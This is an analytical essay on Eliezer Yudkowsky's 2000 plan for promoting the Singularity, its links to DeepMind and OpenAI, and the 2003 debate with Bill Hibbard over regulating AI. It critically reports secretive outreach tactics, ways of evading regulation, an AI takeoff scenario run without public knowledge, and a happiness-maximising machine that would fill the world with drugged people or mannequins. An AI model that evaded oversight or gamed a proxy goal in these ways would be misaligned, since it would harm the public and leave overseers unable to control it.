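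Yudkowsky's example was the help that greater minds might give humanity. In a modest version, benevolent people with enhanced intelligence work for the common good, perhaps by making scientific discoveries. In the version Yudkowsky believed, immensely powerful machines rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. An article that describes the modest version breaks the rule twice, because its writer does not believe it and because readers who later discover the plan to take the world apart will realise that. He therefore advised writers to say vaguely that greater minds would help to solve humanity's problems, and to let readers picture whatever they can. When those readers learn about the machines, they will decide that they had pictured the help badly rather than that the writer had deceived them.

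This works only if the two versions differ just in scale. Yudkowsky thought they did, and wrote that the benefits, risks and hopes are the same in both. But people can argue with enhanced scientists, outvote them or put them in prison, and they could do none of this to machines that take planets apart. If they turned out to be less benevolent than expected, the scientists would be very clever criminals, but the machines might kill everyone. Yudkowsky had already granted in 1998 that superintelligent beings might use people for spare atoms, a risk that someone picturing a laboratory would not think of. His own example therefore fails his test, because the fuller account involves a different kind of risk.

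Vague writing also misleads readers. The writer knows roughly what they will picture, knows that it is wrong, and relies on it to keep them calm. If a builder promises to improve a house but plans to knock it down and build a better one, the promise isn't false. The owner would still feel cheated, because they would never have agreed to the plan. Under a stricter rule, the writer would check whether readers who support the idea after the first document would still support it after the last.

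Still, the rule forbids promising readers that they can keep their bodies, which Watson's corrections suggested and Yudkowsky did not believe. It also requires a writer who accepts that self-improvement might stall at human level to say that machines "could" surpass people, not that they will.

### Putting the good news first

The 1996 outline put the doomsday faction first to hold people's attention. By 2000 Yudkowsky had reversed the order. He wanted readers to get excited about the Singularity before they reached a long discussion of why most of its apparent drawbacks were "moot points". He knew that this could look like leading them "down the garden path". He argued that people weigh costs and benefits partly by feeling, so someone who has felt how large the benefit is will be readier to accept a necessary risk, and that if the benefit really is that large, their feelings are working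 properly. But he thought it would be unethical to use a reader's attachment to the benefit to persuade them that there was no risk.

Presenting the benefits before the risks is not dishonest in itself, provided that the same readers get both, since opening with doom would bias readers too. Under the plan, many readers would not get both, because the article would cover the benefits and leave most of the risks to the Web, where, by Yudkowsky's own account, only some readers would go. He wrote that a document in several steps gives readers a chance to second-guess the author's judgement, but readers who stop at the article don't get that chance. Calling the drawbacks moot also assumes that the author is right about them, and within a few years Yudkowsky no longer thought they were moot.

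### The Ten Suggestions

Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan in *SITE* on New Year's Day. It was 403 kilobytes, about the length of a novel. The next morning he condensed its advice on memetics into "The Ten Suggestions of Transhumanist Memetics", written in mock-biblical English. Several of the suggestions follow directly from the scheme of documents. He tells writers to include Web addresses, since nobody can cover the subject in 2,500 words, and to move their "endless caveats" to the Web pages. What they do write must be true and must still hold up once readers know the whole story.

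Most of the other rules are about feelings. Writers should keep their sense of humour, ask their audience to take the subject seriously, and make the audience share any strong emotion the writers feel. They should begin with the prospect of greater knowledge and of relief for the poor, and leave living forever and getting rich for later. Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that people who think new technology is unnatural will think the same of eternal life, and that complaining about superstition will not change their minds. He hoped to overcome this reaction with feelings that seemed higher, such as the courage to face the unknown and the joy of healing the world. If someone brought up the Borg, the half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*, a speaker could reply that bad television is a poor guide to the fate of humanity. This reply would work because people are used to hearing bad television criticised.

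Two of the suggestions are in tension. One is to give an audience enough future shock to feel but not enough to make it run away. The other is for a speaker whose interviewer expects the usual clichés to break the pattern "by the application of future shock". Anyone following both on live television would have to decide very quickly whether the audience needed more future shock or less.

Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, joked that limiting the shock "takes half the fun out of it". Yudkowsky answered that if he ever wrote ten commandments, the first would be to enjoy the work but never to indulge oneself at the expense of the goal. Sandberg thought the point about shock was important because far too many transhumanists either scare people away or "come across as space cadets". These failures differ because only the frightened listeners have taken the speaker seriously. Sandberg also warned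 speakers to control their emotions and not to turn other people into mere vehicles for them. He added that somebody would now have to write all those Web pages.

Broderick objected to the first suggestion, which told writers not to offend their audience with "ostentatious incredulity". He often used incredulity himself, pretending to find an idea crazy to put conventional readers at ease, then wondering aloud whether it really was. He had written for the public for decades, and in his experience most readers "smirk and flip the page" when a writer plainly states what transhumanists take for granted. He called his method a gambit that might or might not work.

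Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Broderick had ever seen someone smirk and flip the page, and whether he had first asked them to take the subject seriously. He also asked how many readers give up because of the incredulity, and whether it takes one level of future shock or two to lose them. His point, in effect, was that nobody had measured any of this, and he admitted that he had no such answers about his own approach either. The question about levels was awkward for him because he had announced a plan with a two-level rule less than a week before. Psychologists later ran experiments on how people react to nanotechnology, but in January 2000 the best evidence available was Broderick's experience, which was limited because writers seldom meet the readers who give up on them.

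Feigned disbelief also conflicts with Yudkowsky's rule against invoking emotions that the writer does not rely on. But Broderick drops the pretence a page or two later in the same article, whereas someone who reads only a first-step document never learns what its writer left out. Yudkowsky partly agreed with Broderick. He accepted that most readers would feel incredulous, but thought they would also feel a flash of hope and admiration, and wanted writers to acknowledge both reactions.

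### Calm is not belief

Many people who used the scale treated it as a ladder of knowledge, with the best-informed at the top. A critic on LessWrong later objected that rational people who can predict that further study will move them up the scale should have moved already.

A person's probability estimate today must equal the expected value of their estimate tomorrow, which is the average of the estimates they might then hold, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives nanotechnology a 20% chance and is about to read a book on it. They think there is a 25% chance that the book will raise their estimate to 65% and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 5%. The average is 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 5% = 20%, so their present estimate is consistent. If they were certain that the book would raise their estimate to 65%, they should already hold that estimate before reading it.

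Yet people who study the future mostly seem to move up the scale. The critic thought this was because they picture a single future and include only the technologies they consider more likely than not. For example, a beginner who cannot tell plausible technologies from implausible ones might give a 20% chance each to nanotechnology, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion arriving in the next century. A better-informed person might give them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect 0.8 of these technologies on average (4 × 0.2 = 0.7 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.8). But the beginner pictures a future with none of them and seems to be at SL0, while the other person pictures nanotechnology and seems to be at SL3. The beginner's picture also conflicts with the beginner's own estimates, which imply a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one will arrive if the four are independent. The critic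 made an exception for SL4, which concerns the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than the number of technologies.

The objection defeats the ladder but not the original scale. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that almost everyone used the levels for what fascinates people, when he had meant what they can "take in stride". New Agers, he wrote, were at about SL −3, because pyramids could still impress them. People can rationally predict that they will become harder to shock, just as someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can expect to be less afraid by the end. The principle also applies only to people's predictions about their own beliefs. An expert can often predict which way a beginner's opinion will move, because the expert already knows the arguments the beginner will meet.

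But this makes the scale less useful for persuading the public than it looks. A person who moves up it becomes calmer about ideas such as Jupiter brains, but may still think they are nonsense. A speaker who takes SL4 to be the correct level may also mistake every objection for a symptom of shock. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky later described "I shock you therefore I'm right" as one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

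### Inferential distance

In 2007 Yudkowsky gave another explanation of why outsiders reject unfamiliar ideas, based on inferential distance rather than fear. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener accepts and what a speaker wants to show. He argued that humans evolved in small bands whose members knew much the same things, so someone who had found water only had to say where it was. People therefore still expect explanations to be short. A speaker with a long argument gives only the last step or two, and the listener hears a strange claim with no visible support and decides that the speaker is foolish or mad.

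The argument for the Singularity has several steps, beginning with the claims that a machine could think and that designing machines is a form of thinking. Most Extropians accepted both before any discussion. A listener who rejects the first claim hears only the conclusion that computers are about to end history.

A speaker could find out whether a listener walked away because of future shock or inferential distance by asking them to repeat the argument. A frightened listener understood enough to give at least the gist, while one who was lost never followed it. Frightened people need smaller changes and gentler wording, while people who are lost need a longer explanation that starts further back. A trail of Web pages could provide either. But Yudkowsky's advice to keep the feedback effect from readers at SL1 and SL2 makes the argument less frightening but harder to follow, because the conclusion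 depends on that effect.

Neither explanation covers people who follow every step, stay calm and disagree. Hanson understood the argument when he disputed it in 1996. Finney and Sandberg were at SL3, only one level below the Singularity, and should have been enthusiastic, but both had doubts. Neither gentler wording nor a longer introduction would have answered their objections.

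## The 2000 plan to recruit programmers and investors first

If gentler wording and longer introductions fail with some people, a speaker can look for listeners who need neither. Besides its writing rules, *The Plan to Singularity* contains a schedule for whom to approach and when. Yudkowsky put the people who could build or pay for an AI first and everyone else last, and hoped he might never need to approach the latter group.

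### The order of audiences

In the short term, Yudkowsky wanted founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers". He meant to find them through Slashdot (a news site for programmers), the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and two science-fiction magazines. He chose these groups to fit his technical strategy, which was to release an AI toolkit as open-source software that anyone may use and improve, and have volunteers do most of the testing. Companies would adopt the toolkit because it made programming cheaper, and an industry would grow up around it. That industry would produce a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself. He thought the work would take about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to continue for three years, so one rich supporter could pay for all of it.

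The next stage was a "Silicon Crusade" to win over Silicon Valley as a whole, through articles in *Wired* and respected figures such as Eric Raymond, the best-known advocate of open-source software. Yudkowsky had once considered approaching such people directly, but decided against it because most of them turned strangers away to preserve their sanity. They would have to read an article and get in touch themselves, so even a campaign aimed at a few hundred people needed some publicity.

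The general public came third. Yudkowsky wanted to begin persuading them "only when necessary", or once the movement could afford a public fight. He thought that with about $10 million, the Singularity Institute could hold conventions and employ one or two people to write about the Singularity, but that "mass evangelism" would have to wait until it had between $100 million and $1 billion. He did not expect much of this money to come from the middle class, because even charities that ask for small donations typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. He just needed ordinary people not to object. The groups whose reactions worried him included Greenpeace, televangelists, and truck drivers who had lost their jobs. If the project could reach the Singularity without its ever becoming a "public policy" issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should."

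A few months earlier, in *>H*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1999) had described a perfect case, in which people all over the world donate their computers' spare time to charity on one day each month. The Singularity Institute, which started the custom, books the January 2008 day and puts out a press release full of technical jargon that avoids the word "Singularity". The AI begins rewriting itself at nine in the morning, and by two in the afternoon the Singularity has happened everywhere, with "No time to panic." The public supplies the hardware without knowing what it is for. By the time of the plan, Yudkowsky had given up on running the AI across the Internet, mainly because it invited protest and regulation, and meant to rent a supercomputer quietly instead.

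### The argument for silence

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for keeping quiet in several places, and they fit together like this:

1. Many people who hear of the Singularity will hate the idea, because it offends their moral principles or because they learned their reactions from *Star Trek*.
2. Some of them will organise and obtain laws against AI research.
3. Those laws will slow the project.
4. Delay may be fatal, because nanotechnology could destroy humanity before there is an AI to prevent it.

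Yudkowsky guessed that at the current pace nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in about 2020, so the project already had ten years to make up. Because of that deadline, he saw a law that slowed AI research as a threat to human survival rather than a nuisance.

Yudkowsky had little evidence that opponents would succeed in passing laws against the project. In the plan, he admitted that no group yet opposed it directly, and he thought a complete, enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as bans on government funding. But he and his friends were already preparing for opposition. Greg Burch, vice president of the Extropy Institute, had started a website listing groups that might threaten transhumanism. When a subscriber found this disturbing, Yudkowsky replied that future opposition was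 a "simple common-sense fact".

His precautions also weaken his argument. He proposed keeping copies of the work abroad, moving the project to Australia or even China, and letting programmers submit code anonymously if they had to "go underground". A hostile law would delay a project that can do all this, but wouldn't stop it. Plans to evade regulation also give the public a better reason for suspicion than anything in *Star Trek*.

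Yudkowsky (2000) described other worries about publicity besides the law in a companion document, *The Singularitarian Principles*. He predicted a "madhouse" if the Singularity happened in public and took more than milliseconds, because everybody who took it seriously would try to influence it. He also expected many "loonies" to attach themselves to the movement if it went public. He therefore asked Singularitarians with religious motives to mention them at most once and then keep quiet.

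Oddly, Yudkowsky published the case for secrecy on the Web and announced it to a mailing list. Within two days John Grigg, an admiring subscriber, quoted back to him the passage about keeping the Singularity quiet until tiny machines had disabled the world's nuclear weapons, and joked that this might upset "the powers that be". Yudkowsky answered that he knew and was writing another section about it.

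### The argument that someone else will speak

Yudkowsky doubted that silence could last. He called it a "pretty fragile situation", because it depended on nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing of the Singularity, believing in it or passing it on. His argument for speaking runs as follows:

1. The Singularity is such a catching idea that if its friends do not spread it, somebody else will.
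2. Some of the versions that spread will be hostile.
3. People are easier to win over if they hear a favourable version first.
4. The idea's friends should therefore reach the public before its enemies do.

Arithmetic supports the claim about leaks. Suppose 1,000 people know of the project and each has a 1% chance of talking to a reporter in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Yudkowsky's general rule was that in any large group, at least one person will do what you are worried about.

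The claim about first impressions is much less well supported. Yudkowsky cited no evidence that a favourable account protects people against a hostile one. Someone who hears a glowing story and then learns of the risks may feel deceived and turn against it. He also suggested that instead of being first, the movement could prepare replies, make its own ideas spread faster, or "corrupt the negative memes" so that they did not lead to active opposition. He did not explain how to do the last without breaking his own rule against lying.

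He also wrote that because leaks were certain and everyone would find out eventually, the ethics of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory were "somewhat moot". But the chance that a patient will hear a diagnosis from a nurse doesn't settle whether the doctor should have disclosed it. It also matters when people find out, since "eventually" could mean the day the Singularity happens.

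The two arguments are compatible if the movement keeps quiet at first and speaks later, which is roughly what Yudkowsky decided. He expected the mainstream press to notice the Singularity once it became popular among technology enthusiasts, and he wanted to seize the initiative then. The right moment is hard to recognise, and misjudging it would either start the controversy too soon or leave the initiative to opponents. Yudkowsky does not seem to have been strict about waiting. When a subscriber published a newspaper article on the subject in February 2000, he called it "a nice Singularity article" and said "we need more of them".

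### One helper per thousand readers

In the plan, Yudkowsky advised assuming that it takes at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian. He counted only people who had read the text, not visits to a web page or copies of a magazine. By "helpful" he meant likely to do something in the early stages, not just sympathetic. He thought the rate would be about ten times higher in an audience already comfortable with major genetic engineering or nanotechnology.

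At those rates, a general article with 100,000 readers produces 100 helpers, and a specialist article with 100,000 preselected readers produces 1,000. But specialist audiences are usually smaller. If only 5,000 people read the specialist article, it produces 50 helpers, half as many as the general one. The specialist article produces more helpers only if its audience is more than a tenth the size of the general one.

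The figure of 1,000 was a minimum, so Yudkowsky's rule gives at most 100 helpers. He estimated the figure, to the nearest power of ten, from experience with his website on the meaning of life. People who visit such a site have already chosen to read about big questions, so people who come across the subject in a newspaper would probably respond less often. He said he was not sure how the rate varied with future shock level.

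A later exchange shows why it matters to count helpers rather than believers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, ran a mailing list about the theory that all possible universes exist. In March 2010, Dai recommended the Singularity to the list in *everything-list and the Singularity* (Dai 2010), having noticed a strong correlation between the two interests. The subscribers were about as well preselected an audience as anyone could find. One of them, Skeletori, objected that a machine redesigning itself faces an enormously complex search, in which progress usually slows down or gets stuck. Another, Jason Resch, asked him to imagine that half of humanity moved into computers and thought a million times faster. After one day they would have lived through 2,700 years, and the people outside would find them incomprehensible. Skeletori replied that he could well believe in that kind of acceleration,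 and that he had misunderstood what people meant by the Singularity. There is no sign, however, that the Institute gained a helper from the exchange.

### What outreach is worth

In an appendix to the plan Yudkowsky explained how he chose between actions. Each action changes the probabilities of various futures, and its importance depends on how far it shifts them and on how much better one future is than another. Applied to outreach, this gives a simple expression:

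**V = N × s × v − p × C**

V is the value of a piece of outreach. N is the number of readers, s is the share of them it convinces to help, and v is the average helper's contribution. For the possible harm, p is the chance of a backlash that would not otherwise have happened, and C is the damage that backlash would do.

The table uses invented figures to show how each term affects the result. It assumes that the average helper gives work worth $500 and that a hostile law would do $100 million of damage to the project. The last column shows how much the outreach would have to raise the chance of a backlash before it stopped being worthwhile.

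| 100,000 readers | Helpers | Average contribution | Total benefit | Break-even chance of backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 | $500 | $50,000 | 0.05% |
| Preselected | 1,000 | $500 | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| Preselected, including one donor of $1 million | 1,000 | about $1,500 | about $1.5 million | about 1.5% |

One donor contributes twice as much as the other 999 helpers together. The rate of persuasion differs between audiences by a factor of perhaps ten, but what people can contribute differs by a factor of thousands or even millions. The choice of audience therefore depends on how much each convert can contribute, which strongly favours investors over the public.

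Whether to address the public depends on the risk of a backlash. In the first row, an added risk of 1 in 2,000 cancels the whole benefit, and nobody can estimate such a risk well enough to tell 1 in 200 from 1 in 20,000. Yudkowsky also wrote that this kind of calculation is the wrong tool when a small change in the assumptions reverses the answer. If the idea would leak anyway, as he believed, the added risk is smaller, because a backlash that would have come regardless doesn't count as added risk.

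The expression leaves out any right people might have to be told. It also assumes that a convert's contribution is a gain, which is a much larger assumption than any of the numbers. The professor who read Yudkowsky's page and thought of retiring contributed nothing. A convert's contribution is negative if they use the idea for a purpose the speaker comes to regard as disastrous, and the loss is larger if the convert is richer and more capable.

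### From the Summits to DeepMind and OpenAI

Yudkowsky almost immediately dropped the idea of recruiting thousands of volunteer programmers, though he still needed a patron. After founding the Institute in July 2000, he added a note that a small private team might build the seed AI and that the Institute did not intend to develop it as open source. In January 2001 he told the Extropians mailing list that he no longer pictured the whole human race linking its computers to create it. He said he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary machines. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked where she could find the project's plans, staff and funding.

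He found one in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. The two met in 2005, and Thiel became a major donor to the Institute. He also helped to launch its Singularity Summit, a public conference first held at Stanford University in May 2006, and spoke there alongside Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Summits let scientists and investors discuss the subject in respectable company. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke at the 2009 Summit, and the physicist Max Tegmark joined the Institute's advisory board in 2010, as Dai reported. The Institute had not necessarily persuaded these people. Bostrom, for example, who was also on the board, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association two years before the Institute existed.

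Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came to the 2010 Summit when they were starting DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk, who had also invested in DeepMind, was alarmed that one corporation might control such a technology, and in 2015 he and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI as a counterweight. Thiel and others pledged money to it. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, told the story of Thiel and Yudkowsky in a 2025 WIRED article, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*.

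The meetings and investments are well documented, but "launched" is a causal claim and needs more support. Altman made a similar claim in a tweet on 3 February 2023, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and credited him with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

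Altman may have been needling a critic. Yudkowsky had attacked the AI companies on the same platform two months earlier, and Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) compared this to rubbing salt in a wound. Altman's three points could still be accurate, but they deserve different degrees of trust. He is a good witness to why he helped found OpenAI and to his own interest in AGI, but less so to other people's interest. He had no part in DeepMind's first funding. The record shows that an introduction was followed by an investment, but not whether Hassabis and Legg would have found the money elsewhere. If Altman is right about how few people took AGI seriously, they had few places to look.

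Altman's point about OpenAI is the most interesting of the three because Yudkowsky was mostly warning about AI by the time of these events. OpenAI's founders talked a great deal about the danger of advanced AI and concluded that they should build it themselves, carefully. To investors and engineers, a warning that a machine could take over the world also implied that such a machine was possible and very powerful, so the warning helped recruit them much as an advertisement would have.

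A small, well-chosen audience seems to have had more effect here than a large one. A message to the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, contrasts Yudkowsky with Kurzweil, whose books fit Metz's theme of "techno-religion" better but "didn't catch on in the same way". Yudkowsky set out to build a community around the dangers of AGI and succeeded. Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Summit's name from the Institute in 2012, and the conference had little influence after that. The comparison is loose because some of Kurzweil's readers went into AI and nobody counted them.

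### Whether this was success

By the standards of 2000, much of the plan worked. Yudkowsky had asked for rich believers in Silicon Valley, programmers who thought a self-improving AI was possible, executives attracted by "the sparkle", and politicians who stayed out of the way. For about two decades he got nearly all of it. Industry leaders now use his old vocabulary in public. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Hassabis as placing humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Altman went further, saying that we are already in it and adding, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." Several leading Google researchers were leaving to start a company that aims eventually to automate machine learning research, which would create the feedback loop Good described.

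Yudkowsky regards the same events as a catastrophe. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, he cried alone at night after OpenAI was founded and thought, "We will not rise above." The New York Times article *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) compared him to a preacher who had been announcing doomsday to Silicon Valley for twenty years. He had recruited people who could build AI, and they kept building it after he came to think no one should.

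In the plan, Yudkowsky foresaw a quarrel with his backers, but he expected them to be the more cautious side. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of donors who liked the sound of the Singularity and then lost their nerve when the AI was ready to run. He considered how to stop timid donors from interfering with the engineers, but not how to restrain bold ones. The split with Thiel shows how little influence a speaker keeps over an influential convert. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, Thiel said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

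Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the companies would have arisen anyway. Computers were getting cheaper, and Vinge had argued in 1993 that the economic and military rewards would keep the work going whatever anyone believed. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the large technology companies rushed to hire researchers in the field. They could see the commercial value without the Singularity Summit. A defender could add that it's better for the leading companies to belong to people who have at least heard the warnings than to people who never have, such as the owners of a trading firm.

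This is a good objection to the word "launched", but a weaker one to the claim that outreach made AGI come sooner. DeepMind was looking for money two years before the Toronto result, when few investors would have listened, and OpenAI was founded largely in response to DeepMind. If the big companies would have caught up regardless, the introduction to Thiel may have brought AGI forward by only a year or two. In 2000 Yudkowsky would not have called that small, because he expected the Singularity to end a death toll that he put at 150,000 people a day. At that rate, getting there two years sooner would have saved about 110 million lives. If his current view of the danger is right, the same acceleration took two years from the time available to make the machines safe.

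## The 2003 dispute over whether the public should have a say

In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky wanted to keep the Singularity from becoming a public issue, largely because he feared regulation. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought leaving the public out was more dangerous. On 9 May, Hibbard (2003) told the SL4 list in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute (then SIAI) had overlooked politics. The argument that followed lasted three weeks under the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis".

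Hibbard was answering *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who he thought were most likely to make AI safe. Hibbard replied that an AI's owners, not its researchers, would choose its values. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not $5,000 ones, and their owners would be corporations seeking profits or governments seeking military and political power. The public had used mass movements and elected governments to restrain such owners before, when they sold dangerous cars or polluted rivers, and Hibbard wanted it to restrain the owners of AI in the same way.

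### Prohibit, ignore or regulate

On 26 May Hibbard set out three policies governments could adopt. The first was to prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* in 2000. Hibbard thought this would fail because people want the wealth and leisure AI would bring, and because outlaws would build it anyway unless technical progress stopped worldwide. The second was to leave AI unregulated, as the Institute and most SL4 members preferred. Hibbard thought some institution would then cut corners on safety, perhaps for only "mildly selfish motives", and its AI would probably start the Singularity. The third was to allow AI but regulate it, which he called the best of a bad set of choices.

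He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0" but gave no calculation for that figure, and much of his case depends on it. Even a poor law is worth trying if disaster is nearly certain without one, but if the chance is one in five, such a law could easily make things worse.

Hibbard also answered list members' objections. Some had said that officials were too stupid to understand AI designs. He called this prejudice, pointed to the government scientists of the Manhattan Project, and said designers should have to convince inspectors. Others feared that the law would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could outspend them. He imagined a federal project with a budget at least comparable to American defence spending, then $400 billion a year. He admitted that an outlaw might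 still use AI to destroy the world with nanotechnology, but thought regulation would increase that risk by less than it reduced the risk of unsafe AI.

He said less about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the democracies, being richer, would build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. But a race gives each country the same motive to cut corners that he had complained about in corporations.

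### Naming one regulation

Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that no advocate of regulation had yet been able to provide one. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, but on 29 May he offered a draft. It required any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial value. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. He suggested about 10^15 for N, to cover any machine much more intelligent than a human.

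In the strict version of his plan, only a government project could build such machines. Chips capable of more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would detect when someone had linked enough of them together to matter, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, since ambitious projects employ many people, some of whom fall out. In a milder version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams. Hibbard acknowledged that the plan had gaps, since human-level AI might need only 10^11 operations per second and Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations. The limit would also be outdated today, because a single AI data-centre chip can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second.

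Yudkowsky replied within two hours. He wrote that a machine that values the outward signs of happiness could satisfy itself with drugged people or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He warned that it would seem safe until it became powerful enough to replace humans with dolls. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn that happiness comes from things like family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

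Yudkowsky had the better argument. A machine may fully understand what makes people happy and still pursue what its makers rewarded, which under Hibbard's rule was a set of facial expressions and sounds. But the exchange is weaker as evidence against regulation, because public consultations on new laws exist to catch faults in drafts. Hibbard had said that experts would need to rewrite his draft, and one of them found a serious fault in it the same day.

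### Engineering questions and political questions

*The Plan to Singularity* had treated the design of the AI as a matter for engineers rather than politicians. Yudkowsky (2003) explained why in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, his first reply to Hibbard, on 10 May: "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity. He thought that finding a fair arrangement was easy but making an AI that kept to it was very hard, and he feared accidents more than greed. In his view, people who fought over whose values to install were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", since none of them could make the machine do what they meant.

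Yudkowsky then listed what would have to be true for Hibbard's politics to make sense. Among other things, officials would have to be able to tell from a design whether it was safe. There would also have to be choices that officials could understand and on which society and the builders had opposing interests, and public control of those choices would have to be worth more than the builders' extra competence. Otherwise, he wrote, "there's nothing worth voting on". Hibbard answered that officials already inspect nuclear reactors, and that Americans had decided through politics to stop building new ones. He also thought the opposing interests were obvious, because an AI built to maximise profits might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense.

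Yudkowsky was right that a vote cannot make a faulty design work, but engineers cannot decide how much risk other people should run. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A healthy 20-year-old has good reason to wait. A patient with a year to live, who hopes that a superintelligence will find a cure, has an 80% chance of surviving if the project goes ahead now and almost none if it waits. Both want the same AI with the same values, but they could still vote on whether to wait.

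### How long society would have to react

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, thought the main disagreement was about the speed of AI takeoff. Hibbard quoted him as saying that regulation and careful peer review could help in a soft takeoff, that a hard takeoff would offer no such safeguards, and that much of what the Institute said concerned a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff and did not find that reassuring. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of the point, writing that he might treat AIs as "ordinary politics" if they could not rapidly improve themselves.

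Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, because a machine would need long experience to learn good judgement, as people do. He therefore thought regulation could wait for a breakthrough and would be "counter-productive" before one. He conceded that regulation would come too late if the Singularity happened very quickly, as in Yudkowsky's 1999 story, where it takes five hours.

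However, a hard takeoff rules out only a late response, since a limit on computing power could be in force years earlier. But Hibbard expected people to demand such a law only after they had seen intelligent machines. If the takeoff is hard, somebody has to persuade them before there are any such machines to show them, which makes outreach both harder and more important than in Hibbard's scenario.

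Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, returned to the subject before the first Singularity Summit. He asked whether the Institute meant to build an AI first and have it take over the world "before governments have time to react", and if not, how it would enforce its safe design without governments. In 2003 Yudkowsky had written that nobody could force a safe design on an unwilling programmer, since even willing ones would struggle to understand the method. That leaves building a safe AI first or stopping everybody else from building AI, which would require governments to act, as Yudkowsky now asks them to.

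Hibbard also predicted that when machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, perhaps decades later, many people would be frightened, politicians would respond, and the only question would be whether to prohibit AI or regulate it. This has largely come true. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. By December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had made three major proposals for a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like Hibbard's inspectors. Reason reported in November 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. But none of these bills has become law. Hibbard thought voters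 would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power, and he overestimated how quickly their fear would produce legislation.

### Whether people can judge, and whether they must judge well

Samantha Atkins, who had questioned Yudkowsky's plans in 2001, thought Hibbard's trust in the public was absurd. She wrote on 21 May that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq or Russia on a map, and barely understand simple algebra. She told him, "Your faith in them is touching." She cited no surveys, but few people would claim the average voter can check the design of an AI.

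Hibbard had asked voters only to demand safety. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of designs. Most people cannot explain how a reactor works, but reactors have inspectors because voters wanted inspections. Atkins's objection still has some force, because voters who know nothing about a subject may not notice when politicians appoint bad inspectors. It also excludes far more people than she intended. Yudkowsky believed that guidelines could make a project safe only if its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves, and by that standard nearly all AI researchers were as unqualified as the public.

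Yudkowsky's own complaint was about overconfidence. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote on 29 May. He argued that Congress cannot understand how little it knows, and that people who feel they have the voters' support lack the humility to survive the Singularity. This fear is reasonable, but it applies to programmers too. Yudkowsky had given up his 1996 certainty that superintelligent beings would spare him, but nobody would have had the authority to stop him if he had kept it.

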